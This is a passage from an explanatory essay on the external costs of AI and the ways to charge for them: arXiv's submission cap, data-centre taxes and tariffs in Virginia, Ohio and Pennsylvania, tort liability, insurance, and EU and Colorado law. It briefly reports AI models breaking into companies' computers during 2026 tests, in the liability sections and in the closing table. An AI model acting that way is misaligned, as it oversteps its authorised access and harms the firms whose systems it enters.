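Monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 26,646 a year later (RMF24, *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*) and 40,363 in September 2026. That month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every four or five papers. In October, the first month under the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Growth at the past year's average rate would have produced about 41,800, so the cap had no visible effect on the total. It may still have shifted moderators' time toward authors who submit less, which was its stated purpose. But it limits papers per person and not the number of people, so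 total submissions can still grow if more people submit.

arXiv's rules meet some of Ostrom's conditions well. Since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, which draws a boundary around the users. The moderators are experts in the fields they check, and arXiv divides its work by subject. The rules fit local conditions less well, since the same cap covers every field even though submissions have grown more than sixfold in two years in the AI category and doubled elsewhere.

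Users also have little formal power over the rules. When arXiv decided to require an English version of every paper, its announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments. Administrators called this record pushback but went ahead, Physics Today reported. The penalties are not graduated either. Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension for a first offence, though only on "incontrovertible evidence" such as invented references, according to CERN Courier (2026). A section chair has to confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal. After the suspension, a journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will, ETV Bharat (2026) reports.

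The rules may still work despite these gaps, because Ostrom drew her conditions mostly from small, stable communities, while arXiv serves strangers worldwide who may need firmer rules. The cap protects the commons at its current size but does not enlarge it, and the biologist Avasthi (2026) makes the more basic objection that it limits the pace of science to the time volunteers can spare. AI and automated laboratories let some researchers do good work much faster, but the cap treats their third paper of the month like anyone else's.

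### Community benefit agreements

When a developer wants to build a data centre, a local government can bargain for all its residents at once. In return for permission, it may ask for money, quieter equipment or limits on water use, in what is often called a community benefit agreement. *Communities Should Capture the Benefits of AI Data Centers* (Kreps, 2026) argues that officials should be wary of rejecting projects immediately and should negotiate better terms instead. The numerical example supports this where the project is worth more than the harm it does. A neighbour who forbids the service ends up with nothing, while one who sells permission for 40 units ends up $400 ahead.

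In 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, declined to rezone farmland for a data centre, and the developer, Related Digital, sued. The township settled and let the project go ahead in return for $14 million, including $8 million for fire departments and $4 million to preserve farmland, along with restrictions on noise and water use. The lawsuit weakened the township's bargaining position by putting its right to refuse in doubt.

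When officials negotiate, their decision binds everyone in the town, which avoids both free riders and hold-outs. But the whole town can share the money while the residents nearest the source get most of the noise, unless the agreement sets something aside for them. People outside the town may get nothing. Officials in Southaven could have negotiated favorable terms over SpaceXAI's turbines and still left out the two-thirds of affected residents who live in Tennessee.

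## Can taxes and other charges make operators pay for the harm?

A Pigouvian tax does not require neighbours to negotiate, and it can cover people who live outside the town that issued the permit. But the government has to estimate the harm, which the people involved do themselves when they bargain.

An operator that pays a tax of t dollars per unit stops adding units when the benefit of one more equals its cost plus t. At the social optimum, that benefit equals the unit's cost plus its harm to outsiders, so the operator stops there if t equals that harm.

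In the earlier example, an operator running q units gains 100 − q dollars from running one more, and that unit costs the operator $40 and does $20 of harm. With a tax of t dollars per unit, the operator stops where 100 − q = 40 + t, so it runs 60 − t units. A tax of $20 reduces use from 60 units to the best level, 40. At any other rate, society loses ½(t − 20)² dollars compared with that level. A tax of $10 leaves use at 50 units and a tax of $30 cuts it to 30, and society loses $50 in either case. With no tax the loss is $200, so a tax at half the right rate removes three-quarters of it. A tax above $40 would cause a larger loss than no tax.

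The $20 tax raises $800, which equals the remaining harm, but the money goes to the treasury. Faivre and Cen point out that outsiders may receive none of it unless the law reserves it for them.

It also matters whether the government taxes the harm or the service. Suppose quieter equipment costs $5 per unit and cuts the harm from $20 to $8. If the tax equals the harm, the operator buys the equipment, because $5 plus an $8 tax is less than a $20 tax. It then runs 47 units, and society's net gain rises from $800 to about $1,105. If the tax is $20 per unit however noisy the service is, the operator has no reason to buy the equipment.

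### A price or a limit?

The government could instead forbid the operator to run more than 40 units. If it knew all the costs and benefits, a limit and a tax would give the same result. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which does better when the government doesn't know them all.

Uncertainty about the harm alone does not favour either the tax or the limit. If a unit does $10 or $30 of harm instead of $20, the operator still runs 40 units under both policies, and society loses $50 either way. The choice depends on what the government does not know about the operator. Suppose the benefit of one more unit will be either 110 − q or 90 − q dollars, with equal probability, and only the operator will find out which. It then runs 50 units in the good case and 30 in the bad one under a $20 tax, but 40 in both cases under the limit. The table shows the average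 loss to society for two kinds of harm.

| Harm from one more unit | Loss with a $20 tax | Loss with a 40-unit limit |
|---|---|---|
| Always $20 | $0 | $50 |
| Nothing at 30 units, then $2 more with each unit | $67 | $17 |

When the harm is constant, the operator's adjustments under the tax are exactly right. When the harm rises steeply, the best levels are about 43 and 37 units, and the tax lets use swing too far. Weitzman's rule is to use a price if the operator's benefit from further units falls faster than the harm rises, and a limit if the harm rises faster. The average advantage of the tax is

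σ²(b − h) / 2b²

where b is how fast the benefit falls, h is how fast the harm rises, and σ² is the variance of the uncertain benefit, here 100. The formula assumes that surprises about the benefit are unrelated to surprises about the harm.

A charge suits carbon dioxide from data centres, because one site's emissions barely change the damage done by the next tonne. When a power grid is near its limit, a little more demand can cause a blackout, so a rule that cuts data centres off first is safer than a charge they might choose to pay. The release of a model that makes cyberattacks much easier may also call for a limit, because the harm could jump as soon as attackers have the model, and nobody can take it back. For many other effects of AI, nobody knows how quickly harm rises with use, so this reasoning cannot show whether a charge or a limit is better.

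### What to tax

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts the options into taxes on data centres, chips, data, automation, and AI companies and their products, plus general reforms such as a higher corporate income tax. It does not recommend one approach over the others. The table compares six possible tax bases, the things a government measures and taxes. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

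| Tax base | What it measures | Harm it tracks | Who ends up paying | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Kilowatt-hours used | Strain on the grid and, roughly, emissions | Data-centre operators and their customers | Move, or generate power privately if the law omits it |
| Water | Gallons withdrawn | Local shortages | Data-centre operators and their customers | Move, or switch to cooling that uses more electricity |
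| Chips | Processors bought or imported | Growth in computing, very loosely | Data-centre owners and their customers | Install the chips abroad |
| Tokens sold | Use of models by paying customers | Harms that grow with use | Mostly customers | Run a model in-house |
| Revenue | Sales of AI services | No particular harm | Customers and shareholders | Bundle AI with other products |
| Automation | Work moved from people to machines | Lost payroll tax and losses to workers | Employers, their customers and staff | Avoid hiring instead of laying people off |

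Electricity and water are the easiest to tax because utilities already meter them. Separating AI from a data centre's other work is much harder, but this does not matter if the aim is to protect the grid, since a unit of electricity strains it equally whether it is used to stream a film or run a chatbot. Faivre and Cen also consider taxing the capacity a data centre reserves, which would encourage steadier and more predictable demand. A water tax could exempt recycled water to encourage operators to leave more drinking water for residents.

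A token tax would not cover the training of new models, which happens before anyone buys a token. It would also tax help with homework at the same rate as help with writing fraudulent emails. A tax on purchases of computing power would cover both training and use, but large companies could avoid it by building their own data centres unless the law also taxed internal use.

A revenue tax is better suited to raising money than to preventing harm. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, but that they would owe a tax on revenue. Such a tax would give them no reason to choose cleaner power or safer products, because they would owe the same amount either way.

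In Acemoglu's example, an automation tax of $8 an hour would equal the gap between the worker's $30 wage and the $22 that the worker's time is worth elsewhere. The tax would raise the cost of the $27 machine to $35, so the firm would keep the worker, and the cost of the $20 machine to $28, so the firm would still install it. Both decisions would be right. But the government would have to know what each displaced worker could do instead, and it could not easily count jobs that firms never created.

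The company that owes a tax may not bear its cost. Sellers can pass more of it on to customers who have few alternatives. Faivre and Cen argue that higher prices can be part of the remedy, because they reduce demand for the harmful activity.

### Permits to use computing power

A government can combine a limit with a price by issuing a fixed number of permits and letting companies trade them. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose permits for the energy that large companies use when they run AI models for customers. They leave out training because they fear that a cap would damage research, and they would give the permits away so that companies have less reason to move abroad. A regulator would allocate them by the formula

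permits = amount of computing × benchmark × adjustment

The benchmark is the energy that a unit of computing should need. The adjustment could favour companies that use clean power.

Suppose two companies each run 100 units of computing, the benchmark is 0.9 and the adjustment is 1. Each company receives 90 permits. One uses 0.8 units of energy per unit of computing, so it needs 80 permits and can sell ten. The other uses 1 unit, so it needs 100 permits and has to buy ten. Both gain by becoming more efficient, since they can then sell more permits or buy fewer.

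Bornstein and Bedi also model how much computing a company would choose. If each unit costs a and extra computing improves performance at a rate set by k, the company chooses (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) units. If permits add b to the cost of each unit, it chooses (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)), which is always less. If k = 1 and permits double the cost of each unit (b = a), the company uses 29% less computing.

However, the model treats a company's number of permits as fixed, while the allocation formula gives it more permits when it computes more. The efficient company would receive 0.9 permits for an extra unit of computing and need only 0.8, so the scheme would pay it to expand. If both companies doubled their computing, the total number of permits would double from 180 to 360. Basing the allocation on past years would delay this effect without removing it. As designed, the scheme limits energy per unit of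 computing but not total energy use, so it lacks the main advantage of a quantity limit. Fixing the total number of permits would restore it.

### Virginia's electricity tax

Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, began taxing their electricity at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on July 1, 2026. The tax expires after two years. It also covers power that operators generate themselves, according to *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026), so a company can't avoid it by installing gas turbines like those in Southaven.

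The rate is low compared with the harm. An average kilowatt-hour used by data centres worldwide does about 4 to 12 cents of climate damage, based on the emissions and damage figures given earlier. Bornstein and Bedi cite an earlier proposal for a tax of 5.2 cents. Virginia also charges the same rate for solar power as for gas, so the tax gives operators no reason to switch. An operator would owe about $96,000 a year for each megawatt of constant demand, which is less than 1% of what AI data centres earn per megawatt, on the estimate cited earlier.

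The state will collect at most $600 million a year and refund any excess in proportion to what each operator paid, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. The tax reaches that cap when data centres use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If they used twice as much, the effective rate would fall to 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour even as the strain on the grid grew.

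Virginia also subsidises the same industry by exempting data-centre equipment from sales tax. The exemption cost the state more than $1.9 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to WTVR's *Virginia lawmakers begin data center tax exemption review*. That is over three times the maximum the new tax can raise in a year. The exemption attracts investment, but Wingfield reports an official estimate that the state recovers only about 48 cents in other revenue for each dollar it gives up.

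A legislative committee must recommend ways to raise direct revenue from the industry by December 15, 2026. WVTF's *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting* (2026) reports that Louise Lucas, the state senate's president, said at the committee's October meeting that members still lacked the information to make substantial recommendations. It is too early to tell whether the tax has changed how much electricity data centres use.

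### Ohio's minimum bill

Ohio charges data centres for most of the capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ordered the utility AEP Ohio to create a separate tariff, or schedule of charges, for data centres. The tariff is meant to protect other customers from paying for infrastructure that data centres request and then underuse (PUCO, 2025). It covers new loads above 25 megawatts. Power Magazine reports that these customers must pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years. The previous minimum was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 would therefore pay for 85 megawatts instead of 65.

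A developer who expects to pay for unused capacity has a reason not to exaggerate how much it will need. AEP Ohio reported that projected new demand fell from 30,000 megawatts to about 5,700 after developers had to make financial commitments, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*. The utility's total demand has recently peaked at between 8,000 and 10,500 megawatts, so building for the original figure could have been very expensive.

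This is the clearest evidence that any of these policies has had an effect, but it concerns data-centre plans rather than electricity bills. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association says the 30,000-megawatt figure was speculative. If so, the tariff may have removed requests that would never have led to a data centre. Removing them would still be useful if the utility was about to build for them. The association also argues that smaller contract totals do not change the demand forecasts that AEP sends to the regional grid operator, PJM. Its expert witness testified that the tariff could create several billion dollars in new costs for customers (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More*, 2025). The association has challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court. The state's consumer advocate filed a brief defending the tariff in March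 2026 (Scioto Post, *Battle at the Supreme Court*, 2026).

In August 2026 the commission added protection for households that buy power at AEP Ohio's default rate. Data centres that return to default service must give 180 days' notice, and the utility will buy their power separately and charge them its full cost, according to VW Independent's *PUCO issues customer protection order* (2026). This keeps their purchases out of the default rate, but it cannot fully protect households because power for both groups still comes from the same regional wholesale market.

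Neither measure compensates households for past increases. *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit* (Shillcock, 2026) reports that five data-centre companies separately provided $8.4 million for help with bills, which would reach about 21,000 people. That is about $400 each.

### Pennsylvania's order and the White House pledge

Pennsylvania offers faster permit reviews to developers of large data centres who agree to pay all the grid costs their projects cause. The binding agreement also requires them to secure enough power for their full demand and report their energy and water use. The state will review permit applications immediately for developers who sign. Those who refuse must obtain all local approvals before the review begins, and they lose access to a sales-tax exemption. Governor Josh Shapiro set these terms in an executive order signed on August 18, 2026, which applies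 to data centres with peak demand above 25 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *Pennsylvania Tightens Permitting Rules for Large Data Centers* (2026).

Shapiro used an executive order because the state senate would not vote on the rules after the house had passed them. More than 100 projects are under discussion, but only five had the permits to begin operating when he signed it, according to FOX 29's *Gov. Shapiro signs executive order putting guardrails on Pennsylvania data centers* (2026). The order has therefore had little to affect so far.

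The state's Public Utility Commission regulates electricity rates. In May it published a model tariff, which utilities do not have to adopt. The commission recommends that large customers pay for any grid upgrade that would not have been needed without them, even if others benefit (Utility Dive). In September it took up further questions about rates and about cutting data centres' power when supply is short (DiGangi, 2026, *Pennsylvania PUC to consider ratemaking, ROE and curtailment*).

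Charging a data centre the full cost of an upgrade keeps it from passing that cost to other customers, but the charge can be too high and stop a worthwhile upgrade. Suppose a $240 million line would be worth $200 million to a data centre and $60 million to everyone else. The line is worth building because its total value is $260 million, but the data centre will not pay $240 million for it. Spreading the cost over all customers avoids that problem, but makes households pay for lines that mainly serve others, which is Maryland's complaint about PJM.

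Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on March 4, 2026. They promised to build, bring or buy new power supplies for their data centres and to pay for the infrastructure to deliver the power. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates and pay them whether or not they use the electricity. TechInformed describes the commitment as voluntary. Households can rely on it only where utilities and state regulators write these promises into contracts and rates, as Ohio has begun to do. A company can also keep the pledge and still harm outsiders, for example by running gas turbines next to a town to supply its own power.

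The main proposals in Congress are about sharing AI's gains. Faivre and Cen describe a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed that technology companies pay for a fund for workers and infrastructure. A one-time tax can raise a lot of money, but it gives operators no reason to reduce the harm from their next data centre.

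### Objections to taxing AI

Critics argue that nobody can measure AI's harms well enough to tax them. The numerical example suggests that a rough estimate is often good enough, but it assumes that every unit does the same harm. Suppose two sites are alike except that a unit of service does no harm at one and $40 of harm at the other. With no tax, society loses $800 at the harmful site. A uniform $20 tax, equal to the average harm, cuts the total loss to $400, but half of the remaining loss comes from discouraging harmless work at the clean site. Rates that depend on location or equipment would do better. Even an accurate measure of local harm may not be enough when firms affect one another, since Pinter found that a charge can help in one sector and hurt in another.

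Companies can also move. For years the technology industry defended its incentives in Virginia by threatening to leave, E&E News reports, but other states have since begun to consider restrictions too. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia legislature approves tax on data center electricity consumption* reports that Maine has repealed its sales-tax exemption and that Ohio, Illinois and Arizona have suspended theirs. Moving can reduce the harm if the new site has spare grid capacity and few people living nearby. But carbon emissions do the same damage wherever they occur, so a local tax on them achieves little if the data centre reopens elsewhere with equally dirty power. Governments could instead tax AI services where customers live, which companies could not avoid by moving their servers. Many governments outside the United States already tax other digital services this way.

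A tax may also slow useful innovation, an objection that is strongest where AI creates benefits its operator cannot charge for. If a unit of service does $20 of harm to some outsiders and brings $20 of benefit to others, the correct tax is zero. A government could account for such benefits with lower rates or research grants. Higher costs can also encourage invention. Bornstein and Bedi point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which developed much more efficient models while American export controls limited its access to advanced chips, although we cannot tell from one successful company how many others such limits held back.

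Double taxation is a problem when a new tax covers harm that operators already pay for. If an existing carbon price adds $15 to the cost of a unit that does $20 of climate damage, a further tax should be $5. KPMG's *Virginia* (2026) notes that the state's electricity tax comes on top of all other taxes. The total is too high only if, after subtracting subsidies such as the equipment exemption, it exceeds the harm.

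Some harms should not have a price. If a bank had to pay $500 each time its software rejected a loan applicant because of race, it would keep discriminating whenever doing so earned it more than $500. The tax would in effect sell permission to discriminate, and the applicant would still have no loan. Faivre and Cen accept that harms to people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be poorly suited to taxation. They suggest that money from other AI taxes could pay for the audits and investigations that enforce a ban. Congress provided up to $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI systems, and Virginia's electricity tax could raise that much in about six days.

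## Can liability and insurance make operators take care?

Taxes require a government to estimate harm in advance. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, leaves the estimate to a court, which can look at actual injuries and repair bills. Operators still respond beforehand because they expect to pay later. If each unit of service has a 1% chance of causing a $2,000 accident, an operator who must pay for every accident faces the same average cost per unit, $20, as one who pays a $20 tax on each unit. Under liability, the money goes to the injured people instead of the treasury.

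### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, the operator pays for the harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care. Courts often test this by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Under strict liability, the operator pays however careful it was.

In the earlier tax example, equipment costing $5 per unit cut the harm from $20 to $8 per unit. Suppose the harm now comes from accidents instead of noise but averages the same amount per unit. The equipment is worth buying because it prevents $12 of harm for $5, so a court would find an operator negligent for not having it.

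| Rule | Operator's cost per unit | Units of service | Harm per unit | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $40 | 60 | $20 | $600 |
| Negligence | $45 | 55 | $8 | $1,073 |
| Strict liability | $53 | 47 | $8 | $1,105 |

Either rule makes the operator buy the equipment. Under negligence, it then owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it runs eight units too many. Strict liability makes it pay for those accidents too, so it runs the socially optimal number. The extra use under negligence costs society only $32 here, but that cost grows when precautions leave more risk. If the equipment cut the harm only to $14, the cost would be $98.

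In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues for strict liability. (Tort law covers injuries that people cause one another outside a contract.) Under existing American law, he writes, deciding not to build or deploy a system does not count as a reasonable precaution. So a victim has to identify something else the developer should have done, which may be impossible when nobody fully understands the system. Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and Weil thinks they could treat some advanced AI the same way.

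Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence, partly because it takes more account of benefits to outsiders. If each unit in the example also benefited outsiders by $8, the social optimum would be 55 units. The operator would produce 55 under negligence but only 47 under strict liability. The better rule therefore depends on whether the leftover accidents outweigh the benefits that operators cannot charge for, and for most uses of AI nobody has measured either.

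Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule to make negligence easier to prove. If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, a jury could hear the case without further evidence of carelessness. The rule might cover the models that broke into companies' computers during tests in 2026.

### When the harm is larger than the firm

A firm cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion faces a 0.1% chance this year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the firm can lose only $1 billion, so its expected loss is $1 million. A $20 million precaution that halves the chance would reduce expected harm by $50 million but save the firm only $0.5 million, so the firm does not take the precaution.

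A negligence rule gives the firm slightly more reason to take the precaution, because doing so frees it from liability and saves it the full $1 million. That is still far less than the precaution's $20 million cost. Under strict liability, the firm would need assets of $40 billion before the precaution paid for itself, since 0.05% of $40 billion is $20 million. Large companies may therefore be more careful than small ones, but a large company can protect its assets by putting its riskiest work in a small subsidiary.

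Measures that limit the size of a disaster are worth even less to the firm. Cutting the harm from $100 billion to $50 billion saves it nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it. As Weil writes in Noema, a company in that position has no financial reason to care about causing still more harm.

### Punitive damages for near misses

No court can collect $100 billion from this firm after a disaster, so Weil would make it pay earlier. He would add punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation, when a company causes a smaller accident linked to a risk too large to insure.

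Suppose the flaw that could cause the disaster also has a 20% chance of causing $10 million of damage this year. Ordinary liability leaves $99 million of the disaster's expected harm unpaid. Punitive damages of $495 million for the smaller accident would make up the difference, since 20% of $495 million is $99 million. If the $20 million precaution halves the chance of each event, it now reduces the firm's expected liability by $51 million, the same as the reduction in expected harm to society, so the firm takes the precaution.

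Weil's scheme works only if small accidents usually come before large ones. If the smaller accident had a 2% chance instead of 20%, the punitive damages would have to be almost $5 billion, which the firm could not pay. Weil accepts that the scheme would work badly where developers expect few small accidents before a large one.

A firm might also prevent the small accident that serves as a warning without reducing the risk of disaster. A cheap patch that did this would save the firm $101 million. Weil proposes tying the damages to how closely the two risks move together. The damages would be high only if the cheapest ways to prevent the small accident would also make the disaster less likely. Someone would have to estimate that relationship for an event that has never happened.

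American law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on disasters that did not occur. The award in the example is also almost 50 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Weil expects legislatures to be more promising than courts, but a statute would still have to satisfy the Constitution.

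### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require companies to carry liability insurance before they train or deploy advanced systems, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. He was still presenting this alongside strict liability and punitive damages in February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026). The insurer becomes a second decision-maker with its own money at stake, which helps if a company's managers underrate the danger.

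If the $1 billion firm had to insure against the full $100 billion, an insurer would charge at least $100 million for the year. The insurer could cut that price by $50 million if the firm adopted the $20 million precaution, so the firm would adopt it. With only $10 billion of cover, the saving would be $5 million and the firm would refuse. Cover would have to reach $40 billion for the saving to match the precaution's cost. The compulsory scheme for American nuclear plants provides about $16 billion per accident, most of which the plants' owners would contribute after the accident.

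The insurer must also be able to tell careful firms from careless ones. If the insurer charges every firm the same price, insurance can make firms less careful, because they no longer pay for their own accidents.

Shared models also make AI risks harder to insure, because many customers can suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will very rarely receive more than 130, so $130 million is almost always enough to pay them. If every customer uses the same model and they all fail together, the insurer faces a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. The average cost is $100 million in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs access to $10 billion to cover the risk.

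In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business whose policy excludes such claims has to pay them itself, which gives it more reason to be careful if it has the assets to pay. If it doesn't have them, the exclusion leaves its victims with less protection.

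Other insurers sell AI cover. Munich Re has offered insurance against poor model performance since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London that can pay out if an AI tool performs worse than expected, such as when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with a safety standard and audits, which is closer to the role Weil has in mind. Policies based on performance mostly protect operators from unreliable systems, and would not necessarily pay when a system performs as expected but harms outsiders.

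### Proving who caused what

Even a rich and fully insured operator escapes liability if nobody can prove that it caused the harm. The gas turbines at Southaven cause an estimated 4 to 18 deaths a year among about 116,000 people. Roughly 1,000 people in a population that size would die each year anyway. Even at the high estimate, the chance that the turbines caused any particular death is less than 2%, and a civil court normally requires more than 50%. Every family could therefore lose its case even if the turbines did cause 18 deaths a year.

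Small, scattered losses have a similar problem because suing costs more than each victim could recover. If one victim in four sues and wins, the operator pays a quarter of the harm. Courts can correct this by multiplying the damages by four, which is a traditional reason for punitive damages. They can also let victims sue together. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over pirated books it had downloaded, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Copyright law allows fixed damages per work, so the authors did not have to prove how much each had lost, but no such rule exists for most harms from AI.

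Courts may also split responsibility between the developer and the operator. In 2019 a Tesla driver in Florida using the Autopilot driver-assistance system reached for a dropped phone. The car ran off the end of a road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old standing nearby. In August 2025 a jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million, a third of the total compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict shows that a developer can be held liable even when the operator is mostly at fault, but it came more than six years after the crash.

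Most of the early lawsuits over language models concern their users. In two of the cases that Ramakrishnan lists, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, parents sued after their teenage children, who had used chatbots, killed themselves. A federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed in 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide them. A lawsuit filed in December 2025 comes closer to an externality because the victim was not the user and had not agreed to anything. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself.

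### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes it easier to sue over AI. It treats software as a product, even when people use it over the internet, and AI developers as manufacturers. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

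Several provisions make it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. A person suing over an AI system does not have to explain how it works. The company can rebut these presumptions.

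When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. A hacker's involvement does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a security defect. A manufacturer that controls updates remains responsible for defects they introduce. Manufacturers cannot use contracts to limit what they owe the victim, and governments cannot cap the total.

But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used purely for professional purposes, and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. Only individuals can claim, so the companies that AI models broke into during the 2026 tests could not have used it. It also applies mainly to manufacturers, importers and sellers. A bank that uses another firm's model is not liable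 under it, although a company that develops a system for its own use can be. A system that works safely is not defective under the directive, even if its noise keeps neighbours awake.

The law, formally Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that companies first put on the market or into service from December 9, 2026. National parliaments must write it into their own law by then. In June, only Hungary had done so, and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had still not published a draft five days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An EU directive generally does not bind private companies directly, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older rules. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed similar treatment of software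 in October and will not issue a final report until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled some of the gaps. It would have let courts presume a causal link between someone's fault and the damage done by an AI system. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) points out that it would have helped job applicants sue over discriminatory recruitment software. The Commission saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the proposal, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, and formally withdrew it in October 2025. Job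 applicants can still sue under national discrimination law, but without the proposed help in proving a case.

### Colorado and other American laws

In the United States, a lawsuit against the software company Workday tests who is responsible for discriminatory hiring software. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools rejected him from more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

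A Colorado law divides liability for discrimination between the developers and operators of automated systems. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026. The law covers systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education, insurance, health care and essential government services. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a court hearing a discrimination case under state law to divide fault between the developer and the operator, which the law calls the deployer, according to how much each contributed. The developer is liable only if the operator used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to.

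Suppose an applicant wins $100,000 and the court finds the employer 70% at fault and the developer 30%. If the employer is bankrupt, the applicant may collect only $30,000, because the law does not create a new right to recover the full amount from either company. Europe's product liability rule does provide that right, but it would not cover this kind of harm. Dividing the damages gives each company a reason to fix its own part of the problem but leaves the victim with the risk that one of them cannot pay.

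Colorado also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Without that rule, a powerful software supplier could require every employer to cover its losses, and would have little reason to test for bias. The companies may still buy insurance. The new law replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. The earlier law had no such liability rules (Holland & Knight, 2026), but it included a duty of care and required impact assessments, both of which the new law drops (National Law Review, *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions*, 2026).

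Colorado's new AI law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It gives individuals no new right to sue, so they have to use existing discrimination law, while the attorney general enforces the new law's other duties. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended because of xAI's suit against the earlier law.

Some bills elsewhere would expand developers' liability, while others would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain technical information. A 2025 Rhode Island bill came closest to Weil's approach, since it would have made developers strictly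 liable for some injuries to people not using the model.

### Which harms liability can reach

| Harm | Can liability reach it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi injures a pedestrian | Yes | The victim, cause and company are clear |
| Charging lots keep neighbours awake | Often | Nuisance law does not require a defect |
| An AI agent breaks into a company's systems | Often | Computer records can show the cause, but some financial losses may not count |
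| Hiring software discriminates | Sometimes | Discrimination is illegal but hard to detect |
| A criminal uses a model in a cyberattack | With difficulty | The victim has to identify the model and link the developer to the attack |
| Turbine pollution shortens lives | Poorly | Nobody can tell which deaths it caused |
| A disaster costs more than the firm owns | Partly | Victims can collect only the firm's assets and insurance |
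| Fewer people answer questions in public | No | The losses are scattered, and readers have no legal right to the answers |
| AI lowers wages or makes phones dearer | No | The law generally permits losses from competition |

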